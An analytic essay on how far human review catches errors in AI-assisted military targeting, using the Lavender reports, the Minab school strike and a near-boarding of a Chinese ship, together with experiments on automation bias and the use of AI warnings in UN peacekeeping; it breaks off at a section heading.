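In April 2024, the army disputed the reports' central claim, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and to verify that the target meets the legal definitions and the army's further restrictions.

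Both accounts may be at least partly true. The army's reply concerns what its rules require, while the officers described what they did under pressure in the first weeks of a war. A rule can require an independent examination without preventing officers from finishing it in 20 seconds. Records of how long reviews took and how often they ended in a refusal would settle much of the dispute, but the army has not published any.

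If the officers' account is accurate, human judgement failed at the nomination step, when the army decided to adopt whole lists after checking only a sample. Like the officer with 90 seconds, the people who gave later approvals had neither the evidence nor the time to find the wrong names. Even if the army's description of the software is correct, a similar risk arises whenever staff treat a database match as a finding. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, use the Israeli case to argue that such systems now help identify, select and nominate targets, and may leave people little meaningful role in decisions with legal consequences.

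### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that an American airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other death counts range from more than 150 to 175. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. This is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court applies.

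The United States has not officially accepted responsibility, although Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues reported in *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* that American investigators had made a preliminary finding that the US military hit the school by mistake while attacking an Iranian base next to it. The Pentagon had still not published its investigation in late October 2026, and Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections.

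Several news organisations have traced the mistake to the same outdated record. The school building was once part of a compound belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite pictures from 2013 show a single compound, but pictures from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance for the school, according to CNN findings reported in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. American databases still listed the site as a Guard Corps facility.

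One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times over the years, but nobody updated the entry. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If all these dates are right, the fence was already standing when the satellite took that picture. Comparing it with an older picture would have given a reviewer a reason to look further, although a fence alone does not prove that a building is a school. An internet search would also have given a reviewer a reason, because even Iranian business listings included the school.

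AI's part in the strike remains disputed. In March, Albergotti reported that people were to blame, citing former military officials and others who knew parts of the campaign. Analysts had missed changes in the satellite imagery and public information about the school, or had failed to add them to the database. In this account, AI would probably have avoided the error, because software can compare more images and read more documents than a person can.

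Bloomberg published a less favourable account in October, based on people involved in the internal review. They said that Maven had recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site beforehand, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. The retired general David Petraeus has said that he believes a person made the final decision. Bloomberg's account is compatible with that view, since nothing in it suggests that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

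In both accounts, people created the false record and left it in place for about a decade, so the accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. It is still unclear whether Maven made it easier for that record to lead to a strike, but it probably did if Bloomberg's sources are right. According to the Bloomberg reporting that Keating cites, the school was one of about 1,000 targets that American forces struck that day, in a barrage that Maven made possible. Earlier reports said that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The similar totals do not show that American forces struck exactly what the software proposed.

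But speed does not fully explain the error. People had looked at this building repeatedly in peacetime, presumably with far more time than in February, without correcting the entry. A slower process in the last few days would have helped only if it had included someone with current information about the building and a reason to doubt the label.

Human judgement therefore failed at two steps: in target development, where the entry stayed unchanged despite the 2019 note and several reviews, and in the checks before the strike. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers normally recheck deliberate targets in the last 24 to 48 hours and can ask for computer analysis of anything odd. It is unclear whether anyone did so in this case, or whether Central Command carried out the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping the vetting would be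 unthinkable for strikes on the first day of a campaign. The person who gave the final approval would probably have struggled to catch the error, because the file described a military site and reviewers had raised no objection.

Critics say old data do not excuse the attack. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), called relying on outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law requires. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on precision warfare quoted in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, said nobody had checked whether the site was still a military target or whether civilians were there. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first headed Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, so much that in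 2017 he could hardly find people to fill the posts.

### What changed in Maven afterwards

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military also draws on more public information about civilian activity near possible targets, and has tightened the procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) lists these changes in a summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

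They address the right step, because a warning that a supposed naval facility appears in public listings as a primary school might well have saved the people inside if it had reached an analyst in January 2026. But Maven still cannot correct outdated information in the official databases. A person has to act on the warning and then change the record, and until then anyone who uses the database without Maven will still see the wrong entry.

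The changes also depend on reviewers having time to deal with the flags. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, formerly of the US Navy, told the Wall Street Journal in March that the armed forces had underinvested in safeguards to ensure that people critically review AI recommendations, The Decoder reported. Central Command's civilian-harm team has lost nine people, and new software does not replace them. Some defence officials and outside experts still think outdated intelligence could cause more deadly mistakes.

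### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the same war, a false intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

In this case, a chatbot's error could have led to the boarding of a Chinese ship rather than an air strike. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly drew on both public information and classified intercepts, and got the cargo wrong. With more help from AI, the analyst then wrote up its answer in the usual format of an intelligence report. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that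 the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional product. Later readers had no obvious reason to suspect that its main finding came from a chatbot.

Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, according to two of CNN's sources. One unnamed source said that the episode "almost started a war". A boarding would not necessarily have led to fighting, but an armed search of a Chinese ship on false grounds would at least have caused a serious crisis between two nuclear powers.

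Officials called off the operation after they re-examined the underlying intelligence and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) places the discovery shortly before the planned operation. Nobody has publicly explained who asked for the review or what made them suspicious, and Keating also writes that it is not known how the error came to light. It is therefore unclear whether a routine check caught the error or one sceptical person happened to ask a good question.

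This entire account depends on four anonymous sources who spoke to one broadcaster. Central Command did not immediately respond to questions about the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not immediately respond to CNN either. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

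On the reported facts, human judgement failed when the analyst accepted the chatbot's conclusion about the cargo, and again when the report went out without a clear account of where that conclusion came from. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out the uncertainty about their sources. In her view, AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where the data come from.

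Judgement worked at the last review before the boarding because somebody went back to the evidence instead of relying on the finished report. It probably helped that the officials had one ship to consider, not 1,000 sites, and could still examine the underlying intelligence. But different parts of the American military and intelligence services use different AI systems and safety procedures, and CNN found that they have no single standard for verifying what the software produces.

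## Why human review weakens under speed and volume

Unlike the officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship, reviewers in a large air campaign may face hundreds of cases, most of them well founded. People tend to check a machine less when it is usually right. Automation bias is the main psychological explanation for weak review, and it takes two forms.

In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, the software labels a lorry as a rocket launcher, and the officer approves the strike although the video shows a load of pipes. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no alert. An officer may not check whether a building is a school because nothing on the screen marks it as one. Omissions are harder to find afterwards because a log of accepted and rejected recommendations has no entry for cases where the software raised no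 alert.

An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes classic automation bias as a commander seeing several plausible targets but giving too much weight to the one the system recommends. Software that filters the list can also keep an option off the screen, and scepticism about the visible options will not reveal the missing one.

People also make the opposite mistake. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when there is good evidence that the machine is more reliable.

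### Two lessons from air defence

In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

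During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three aircrew. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the losses partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its equipment for distinguishing friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. An error in an automated aid set off a series of human and machine failures, and the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made those failures more likely.

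The Patriot crews trusted the machine too much, so a general instruction to be more sceptical of computers might have saved the three aircrew. It would not have helped the airline passengers, because the Vincennes crew trusted the machine too little. Organisations can contribute to over-reliance as well as individual operators, as the Patriot crews' organisation did by making the automated setting the normal one.

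### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

To measure how often people make either mistake, researchers need a task with a known right answer and advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong, because they cannot learn the rate from accidents.

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest such experiment on a military task, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a suggestion from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", which the researchers described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The suggestion was randomly right or wrong, and participants could keep or change their first answer.

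Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, and more often when the task was harder. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that after AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer 20 per cent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. The researchers think a little knowledge makes people confident in the technology before they learn its limits.

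These percentages include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they are not error rates. The participants were members of the public who answered in 2022, when few of them had used a chatbot.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, and the civilians did so in 9 per cent. After adjusting for practice scores and other differences, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent.

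The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser was well tested, and they treated machine and human advisers much the same. That is a sensible way to treat advice. West Point's teaching on AI may be the reason, but the experiment cannot show this, and the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent correct in practice, against 52 per cent for the civilians, who did little better than chance.

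Both groups more often made the opposite error of rejecting correct AI advice, which the researchers counted in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the civilians'. Whatever protected the cadets from bad advice therefore did not make them more willing to accept good advice. These figures probably overstate distrust. Kahn and colleagues describe a comparison limited to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of trials is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice. If the count includes all those rounds, some "rejections" came from people whose first answer was already right. The researchers also acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from participants' confidence in their own first answers.

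The experiment closest to real targeting tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of an actual military decision support system. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, reports two experiments in which participants judged proposed strikes. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when the expected civilian harm was high. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that he and his co-authors found personnel more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. They found no automation bias, and he criticises legal scholars for assuming it without evidence from targeting.

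The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) calls automation bias well documented and applies it directly to targeting decisions. The paper is right about the general tendency, but most of the evidence comes from work other than targeting.

The Israeli result does not show how well people catch mistakes, though, because willingness to approve a strike is different from the ability to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. A group could approve fewer AI recommendations than human ones and still approve most of the wrong ones. It is also unclear whether closing the gap was an improvement, since the extra detail may have helped people judge the strike or may only have made the software more convincing. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

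Trainee officers in Australia paid even less attention to AI. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 of them to act as gunners protecting a patrol. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, sometimes with a weapon and sometimes with a phone or camera. The trainee then decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions.

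The researchers had warned the trainees that the labels could be inaccurate, which may have led some to ignore them. The trainees could also see the stranger for themselves. With only 81 trainees, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, Dobos and colleagues are right that both enthusiasts and critics of military AI usually assume soldiers will pay attention to it.

Senior officers also say their trust in AI is conditional. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about hypothetical AI systems for strategic decisions. They trusted a system more if it was precise, served non-lethal purposes, left some control to people and had international oversight. This suggests that officers do not defer to machines on principle. But people with careful opinions about AI can still approve recommendations without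 reading them when they have many to review in a short time.

### Experiments with chatbots and doctors

Evidence of over-reliance is much stronger outside the armed forces, particularly for language models, which can produce fluent arguments for wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI's answer in place of one's own reasoning. They gave people reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly programmed to give either the correct answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). In an experiment with 359 people, those who consulted it followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*.

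In another experiment, they tested a remedy by paying half of the 450 participants 20 cents for a correct answer and telling them at once whether they were right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reported that the share of faulty advice people rejected rose from 20 to 42 per cent, which means they still accepted most of it. Time limits reduced accuracy but not people's reliance on the chatbot.

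*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which feedback was also decisive. Participants answered questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the accurate assistant persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and the inaccurate one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the accurate assistant persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the inaccurate one 48 per cent.

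The questions were difficult, and an earlier group had answered only 47 per cent correctly without help, so many participants had no firm view to defend. But intelligence analysts are often in a similar position. If an analyst approves a false report about a person in another country, nobody may discover the mistake for months, and the analyst may never hear of it.

Professional training does not fully protect people from being misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, or over 12 minutes per case, and was free to use or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors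 in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others.

Experience had a similarly limited effect in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

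*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more encouraging result from a trial with real patients. Researchers compared the clinical notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot with those of doctors who did not. A classification program could barely distinguish the two sets, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. These doctors could question and examine their patients, whereas the doctors in Pakistan had only a written case.

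### When people defer

The Australian trainees ignored the software, while experienced radiologists made errors by following it. The difference is probably due in part to how hard the advice was to check. Anyone can see whether a man in a clear video is holding a rifle or a camera, but how suspicious a shadow on a mammogram looks is a matter of judgement, which a confident suggestion can sway. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people become more likely to defer to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify independently. It adds that explanations do not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that people are also especially likely to skip verification when their minds are busy with other things.

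Targeting tasks vary widely in this respect. A drone operator watching a vehicle resembles the Australian gunner. An officer who must confirm from phone records and contacts that a person belongs to an armed group can observe almost nothing directly. The operator may disregard a correct warning that a child is in the vehicle, while the officer may accept a wrong name.

Because superiors judge their decisions, commanders can also have a rational career reason to defer to the software, even when they know its limits. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* points out that a commander who overrules the software and turns out to be wrong may look reckless, while one who followed it can say they used the most advanced tool available. Kahn and colleagues add that if an organisation's procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault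 lies with the organisation, not with the operator's psychology.

### From the laboratory to a headquarters

In a good experiment, researchers randomly assign who receives the wrong advice, so they can be fairly sure that the advice caused the extra errors. They cannot establish this in war, where the right answer is often unknown and many errors are kept secret.

The percentages themselves do not transfer to combat, however, and may be too high or too low. An online puzzle with a 20-cent reward probably exaggerates how readily people defer when lives are at stake, since the Israeli personnel were most reluctant to accept the software's advice when many civilians might die. But experiments also make errors easier to catch, because researchers plant so many of them. Half the cases in the treatment group of the Pakistani trial contained one. A good targeting system would be wrong less often,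 which would give reviewers more reason to expect each new recommendation to be correct. An earlier review quoted by Kahn and colleagues found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Most of these experiments also lasted minutes and involved a handful of decisions. None put a targeting team through a 12-hour shift with hundreds of files and a superior who counted approvals. The West Point experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants could correct an identification only after receiving advice. The experiments support the conclusion that people sometimes accept wrong advice they could have caught, and that easy verification and prompt feedback help, but they are not enough to estimate what share of errors a real headquarters would catch.

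### The arithmetic of review

Simple arithmetic shows why that share matters so much. Let N be the number of recommendations, e the share of them that are wrong, and c the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches. Then:

wrong approvals = N × e × (1 − c)

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 10 per cent are wrong, and the reviewer catches 30 per cent of the errors. The reviewer then stops 30 of the 100 errors, and 70 pass. All the figures in the table are illustrative.

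| Situation | N | e | c | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 10% | 30% | 70 |
| Careful review | 1,000 | 10% | 80% | 20 |
| Better software, more recommendations | 5,000 | 5% | 30% | 175 |
| The same, with hurried reviewers | 5,000 | 5% | 10% | 225 |
| Very accurate software that reviewers trust | 1,000 | 2% | 5% | 19 |

Software that is twice as accurate can still lead to more mistakes if the army uses it to produce five times as many recommendations. In the last row, the total is low because the software is accurate. The reviewer stops only one error in 20, so the army has almost no protection if the software becomes less accurate, for instance when an enemy changes tactics.

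A catch rate means little unless we also know how many good recommendations the reviewer rejects. Someone who rejected 30 per cent of the files at random would catch 30 of the 100 errors, as the reviewer in the starting case did, but would also reject 270 of the 900 sound recommendations. One in ten of the approved files would still be wrong. An officer with 90 seconds and nothing but a score is in this position. Rejecting recommendations without distinguishing good from bad reduces the number of strikes but does not make any given strike more likely to be right.

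The catch rate also depends on the time spent on each review, and therefore on N. Reviewing 1,000 recommendations for 20 minutes each takes 333 hours, or about 28 people working a 12-hour shift. At 20 seconds each, one person can finish in under six hours. An Israeli officer gave the 20-second figure for Lavender, although Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such short reviews were probably wrong.

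Armies seldom add reviewers as fast as software adds recommendations. Ten reviewers on 12-hour shifts have 72 minutes for each file if there are 100 files a day. With 1,000 files they have about seven minutes, and with 10,000 they have 43 seconds. At that pace, requesting a newer satellite picture delays the other files, so reviewers will probably ask for one less often, even if nobody orders them to check less. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, fears that judgement under such conditions becomes procedural rather than reflective. The number of American strikes on the first day of the Iran war does not by itself show how long anyone spent on each target, since staff may have prepared many of the files long before.

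Volume matters even when every recommendation is correct. The law permits attacks on military targets but does not require an army to attack all of them, and in the past armies often could not find them all. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human team that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. He and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that generating targets this quickly removes a practical restraint on destruction. More attacks on correctly identified targets would not change the result of the formula for wrong approvals, which includes only mistakes.

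### Two reviewers at one screen

An obvious response is to add a second reviewer. If the second also catches 30 per cent of the errors that reach them, only 49 of the original 100 get through:

1,000 × 10% × 70% × 70% = 49

This calculation assumes that the two checks are independent, so that an error the first reviewer missed is no harder for the second to catch. Checks by two people looking at the same screen are not independent. Suppose that 40 of the 100 errors leave some trace on the screen, such as a blurred image or an old date, and the other 60 leave none. A reviewer who spots three-quarters of the visible errors catches 30, still 30 per cent of the total. An equally good second reviewer then catches seven or eight of the ten visible errors that remain, so about 62 errors pass, instead of the 49 that would pass if the checks were independent.

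Adding more reviewers at the same screen would catch almost no further errors. Ten of them would still leave at least 60 errors, while ten independent checks would leave about three.

Both reviewers may also make the same mistake because they see the same screen. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 76 of which it had answered wrongly. Seeing the model's output led people to adopt its incorrect answers more often than not. The experiment did not test pairs of reviewers, but if a wrong label misleads most people who see it, the second reviewer will often repeat the first one's mistake. Knowing that a colleague has already approved the file is unlikely to make the second reviewer more suspicious.

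The formula's figure of 49 is realistic only if the second reviewer has evidence the first lacked, such as a newer image or information from a call to someone who knows the town.

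## AI warnings in peace operations

Warnings in peace operations often start with someone who knows the area, whereas a targeting team might phone such a person as a second check on its software. For example, a trader may mention to a local assistant on the mission's staff that armed strangers have been asking about the road to the next village. The assistant writes this down, and by evening an officer has to decide whether to send soldiers out at night.

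The UN calls the gathering and analysis of such information peacekeeping-intelligence. The UN Department of Peace Operations' *Policy on Peacekeeping-Intelligence* (2019) lists early warning of imminent threats to life as one of its purposes, "to enable the mission to act appropriately in accordance with its mandate".

Unlike an officer at a targeting desk, who accepts or rejects proposals one at a time, an officer in a peace mission usually has to choose among many places at once, with too few soldiers to cover them all.

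### From a report to a patrol

The UN Department of Peace Operations' *DPO Guidelines on Technical Peacekeeping-Intelligence (TPKI)* (2025) deal mainly with physical evidence such as bomb parts and captured weapons, but they follow the cycle that missions use for all their intelligence. The head of mission and the heads of its military and police components decide what they need to know. Staff then acquire, sort and analyse the information and pass it on.

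Incident reports come from patrols, human rights officers and local contacts, and record who attacked whom, where and when. Radio broadcasts carry threats and rumours, sometimes before any violence. Satellite and drone images can show burnt houses or a new camp. Displacement data show how many families are leaving a place, and those families may have heard of the danger before the mission did. All of these sources have limits. Incident reports are most frequent where the mission already patrols, radio stations repeat false rumours, clouds hide villages from satellites, and families flee floods as well as armed attacks.

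An analyst looks for agreement among these sources. One threatening broadcast means little in a region where threats are common, but it matters more if families left the same valley that week and a patrol found fresh ammunition beside the road. The analyst can connect these reports only if all three are easy to find, and often they are not. Challenges Forum's *Leveraging new technologies to enhance effectiveness and efficiency of peace operations* (2025), a background paper for a partnership of peacekeeping institutions, lists inconsistent data entry and weak data governance among missions' persistent problems. For example, the map will show one raid as two if two officers file it under different spellings of a village's name.

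The Joint Mission Analysis Centre, which serves the mission's leaders, and the military force's own intelligence cell do much of the analysis. The procedure is shorter when there is an imminent threat to civilians or UN staff. The UN Department of Peace Operations requires whoever has the information to send it "via the quickest means" to the intelligence staff, who should then immediately alert the other members of the mission's intelligence coordination body, including its chief of staff.

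Different people have authority over different responses to a warning. A battalion commander can usually order a local patrol, but the force commander decides whether to move a reserve from one region to another. The head of mission and the security staff decide whether to withdraw the mission's own personnel. They have less power over residents, but can advise them to leave, escort them or shelter them at a base. If soldiers meet the attackers, the commander on the spot has to judge whether the mission's rules allow force and whether the situation requires it. Contingents may also consult their own governments before they take a serious risk, which can delay the response even after the right officer has received the warning.

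### Which of the tools use AI

SAGE (Situational Awareness Geospatial Enterprise) is the UN's system for recording and mapping incidents. It is part of Unite Aware, a wider platform that combines several kinds of mission data in one view. In 2025 the UN Department of Peace Operations described SAGE as a database that many missions used alongside Microsoft Excel and i2, a commercial program for tracing links between people and events. SAGE's records contain only what staff entered. Storing and mapping them does not require AI, but someone could train a predictive model on them.

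According to Challenges Forum, Unite Wave uses AI to monitor, transcribe, translate and analyse radio in many languages, and supports missions in the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Lebanon. It covers more stations than a team of listeners could follow.

Translation software can make errors that an analyst may be unable to see. For example, if a speaker uses a local nickname for an ethnic group and the software translates it literally as the name of an insect, a call to "clear out the insects" looks like advice to farmers. An analyst who does not speak the language needs the original recording and a colleague who can understand it. Without them, the analyst lacks the information that meaningful control requires, even though the software only translates and makes no recommendations.

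Challenges Forum also mentions a pilot in South Sudan that mapped displacement caused by flooding and the resulting violence. Most other UN efforts to use AI in missions have aimed to make better use of existing data, improve workflows and share information faster. These tools describe what is happening. A model that ranks villages by the chance of an attack next week would go further, and it would be attractive because UN Peacekeeping already presents its intelligence work as a way to help missions "better predict and prevent attacks".

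### Seventeen alarms and five patrols

To use illustrative numbers, suppose a mission has such a model for 300 villages, and armed groups will attack three of them next week. The model predicts 80 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the villages that will not be attacked. The mission has five patrols to spare.

correct alarms = 3 × 80% = 2.4

false alarms = 297 × 5% = 14.85

share of alarms that are correct = 2.4 ÷ 17.25 = 14%

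The officer in charge receives about 17 alarms, of which about two are right. The model is still useful, because a flagged village is about 14 times as likely to face an attack as the average village. Most of its alarms are false only because quiet villages outnumber threatened ones by 99 to one.

The officer cannot approve all 17 alarms with only five patrols, and rejecting them all would waste the warning. The number of threatened villages the patrols reach depends on how the officer narrows the list.

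| How the mission uses its five patrols | Threatened villages reached, on average |
|---|---|
| At random among all 300 villages | 0.05 |
| At random among the 17 flagged villages | 0.7 |
| Stricter model setting, with a patrol for every alarm | 1.5 |
| Original setting, after a call to each flagged village | 1.8 |

In the third row, the model is set to flag only 1 per cent of quiet villages, but it catches only half of the coming attacks. It raises four or five alarms, and the mission can answer all of them. In the last row, staff telephone a contact in each of the 17 villages. If the contacts report armed strangers or other warning signs in 75 per cent of the villages that are in danger and in 15 per cent of the rest, about four villages remain on the list, and nearly half of them face an attack.

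The calls more than double what the patrols achieve with the same software and soldiers, because the contacts have information that the model lacks.

The best setting therefore depends on whether staff have time to make calls. If they do, the longer list is better because it contains more of the real threats. Otherwise, the mission protects more people with the strict setting. An engineer in another country cannot know whether staff will have time next week, so the mission's own analysts should understand the setting and be able to change it.

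The model also leaves about 283 villages unflagged. On average, 0.6 of the three attacks will happen there, so each of these villages has about a one in 470 chance of being attacked. Sending a patrol to one of them at random would be close to useless. A report of a coming attack would make an unflagged village as urgent as a flagged one only if the report were about 76 times as likely to arrive when an attack is coming as when none is. A call from a known elder who names the armed group, the path and the night might meet that threshold, but a vague rumour would fall far short of it.

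In practice, the power to act without a recommendation lets an officer respond in villages that are not on the list. An officer who treats the list as complete, which is a less obvious form of automation bias, has in effect rejected the 283 unlisted villages without considering any of them.

A false alarm wastes fuel and a day of a patrol's time, and it reduces villagers' trust. After enough false alarms, people may stop believing the mission, and a family that leaves its fields because of a wrong warning may lose its harvest. A missed warning can lead to deaths and, like other errors of omission, leaves little trace in the files. That does not justify a model that flags everything, because with 150 alarms and five patrols, the mission would be almost guessing where to send them.

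A successful warning can also look like a false alarm. If a patrol arrives and the attackers turn back, the database will show an alarm and no attack. Later training the model on those records will lead it to treat the signs as harmless, unless staff have also recorded the patrol.

### Consent, impartiality and the safety of sources

In the United Nations' *Report of the Special Committee on Peacekeeping Operations* (2026), member states reaffirm the three principles of peacekeeping: consent of the parties, impartiality, and no use of force except in self-defence or defence of the mandate. Each principle limits what a mission can know and how it can respond to a warning.

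The host state's consent first affects what data a mission can collect. The committee noted that even drones carrying medical supplies need authorisation and clearance from the host state. It also wants missions to choose new technology in consultation with host countries and with respect for their sovereignty. A government can therefore keep a mission's cameras away from a district where its own army is committing abuses. A model trained on the remaining records will probably rate that district as quiet. Analysts need to know where the mission could not look, because a district with no reports will look the same on the map as one with no violence.

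A mission is impartial if it applies the same standard to every party. Software can make a mission less impartial without anyone intending it. If one community has mobile phones and good relations with the mission while its rival has neither, most of the reports will describe attacks on the first. Patrols will then go mainly to its villages, and the rival will think the mission has taken sides. Challenges Forum expects the dominance of American AI systems to create a similar bias, which missions could bring into their early warning if they adopt such tools uncritically.

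The choice of supplier can also affect a mission's warnings. Challenges Forum describes some past partnerships as ethically dubious data-sharing agreements with defence contractors, and warns that a tool sold to improve the "targeting" of protection work may have helped someone commit atrocities elsewhere. Local people who learn of such a link may stop talking to the mission, and its warnings will then get worse however good the software is.

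Peacekeeping-intelligence must be non-clandestine and stay within the Security Council's mandate, as UN Peacekeeping explains, so missions depend heavily on people who choose to talk. These sources take a risk each time, because if a patrol appears in a village the morning after one person called the mission, an armed group may work out who called. The UN Department of Peace Operations treats the safety of sources, civilians and staff as paramount when a mission decides whether to share technical intelligence. Before passing anything to the host state's forces, a mission must also apply the UN's human rights due diligence policy on support to non-UN security forces.

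Protecting a source can make a warning harder to judge. The officer deciding whether to send a patrol may see only "reliable contact" on the screen, with the source's name and exact words removed. Software adds to the problem when it merges several reports into one score, because the officer cannot tell whether five people raised the alarm or one person raised it five times. A sensible compromise is to let a few analysts see the sources and answer the officer's questions about reliability without revealing any names.

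### What UN texts require of human judgement

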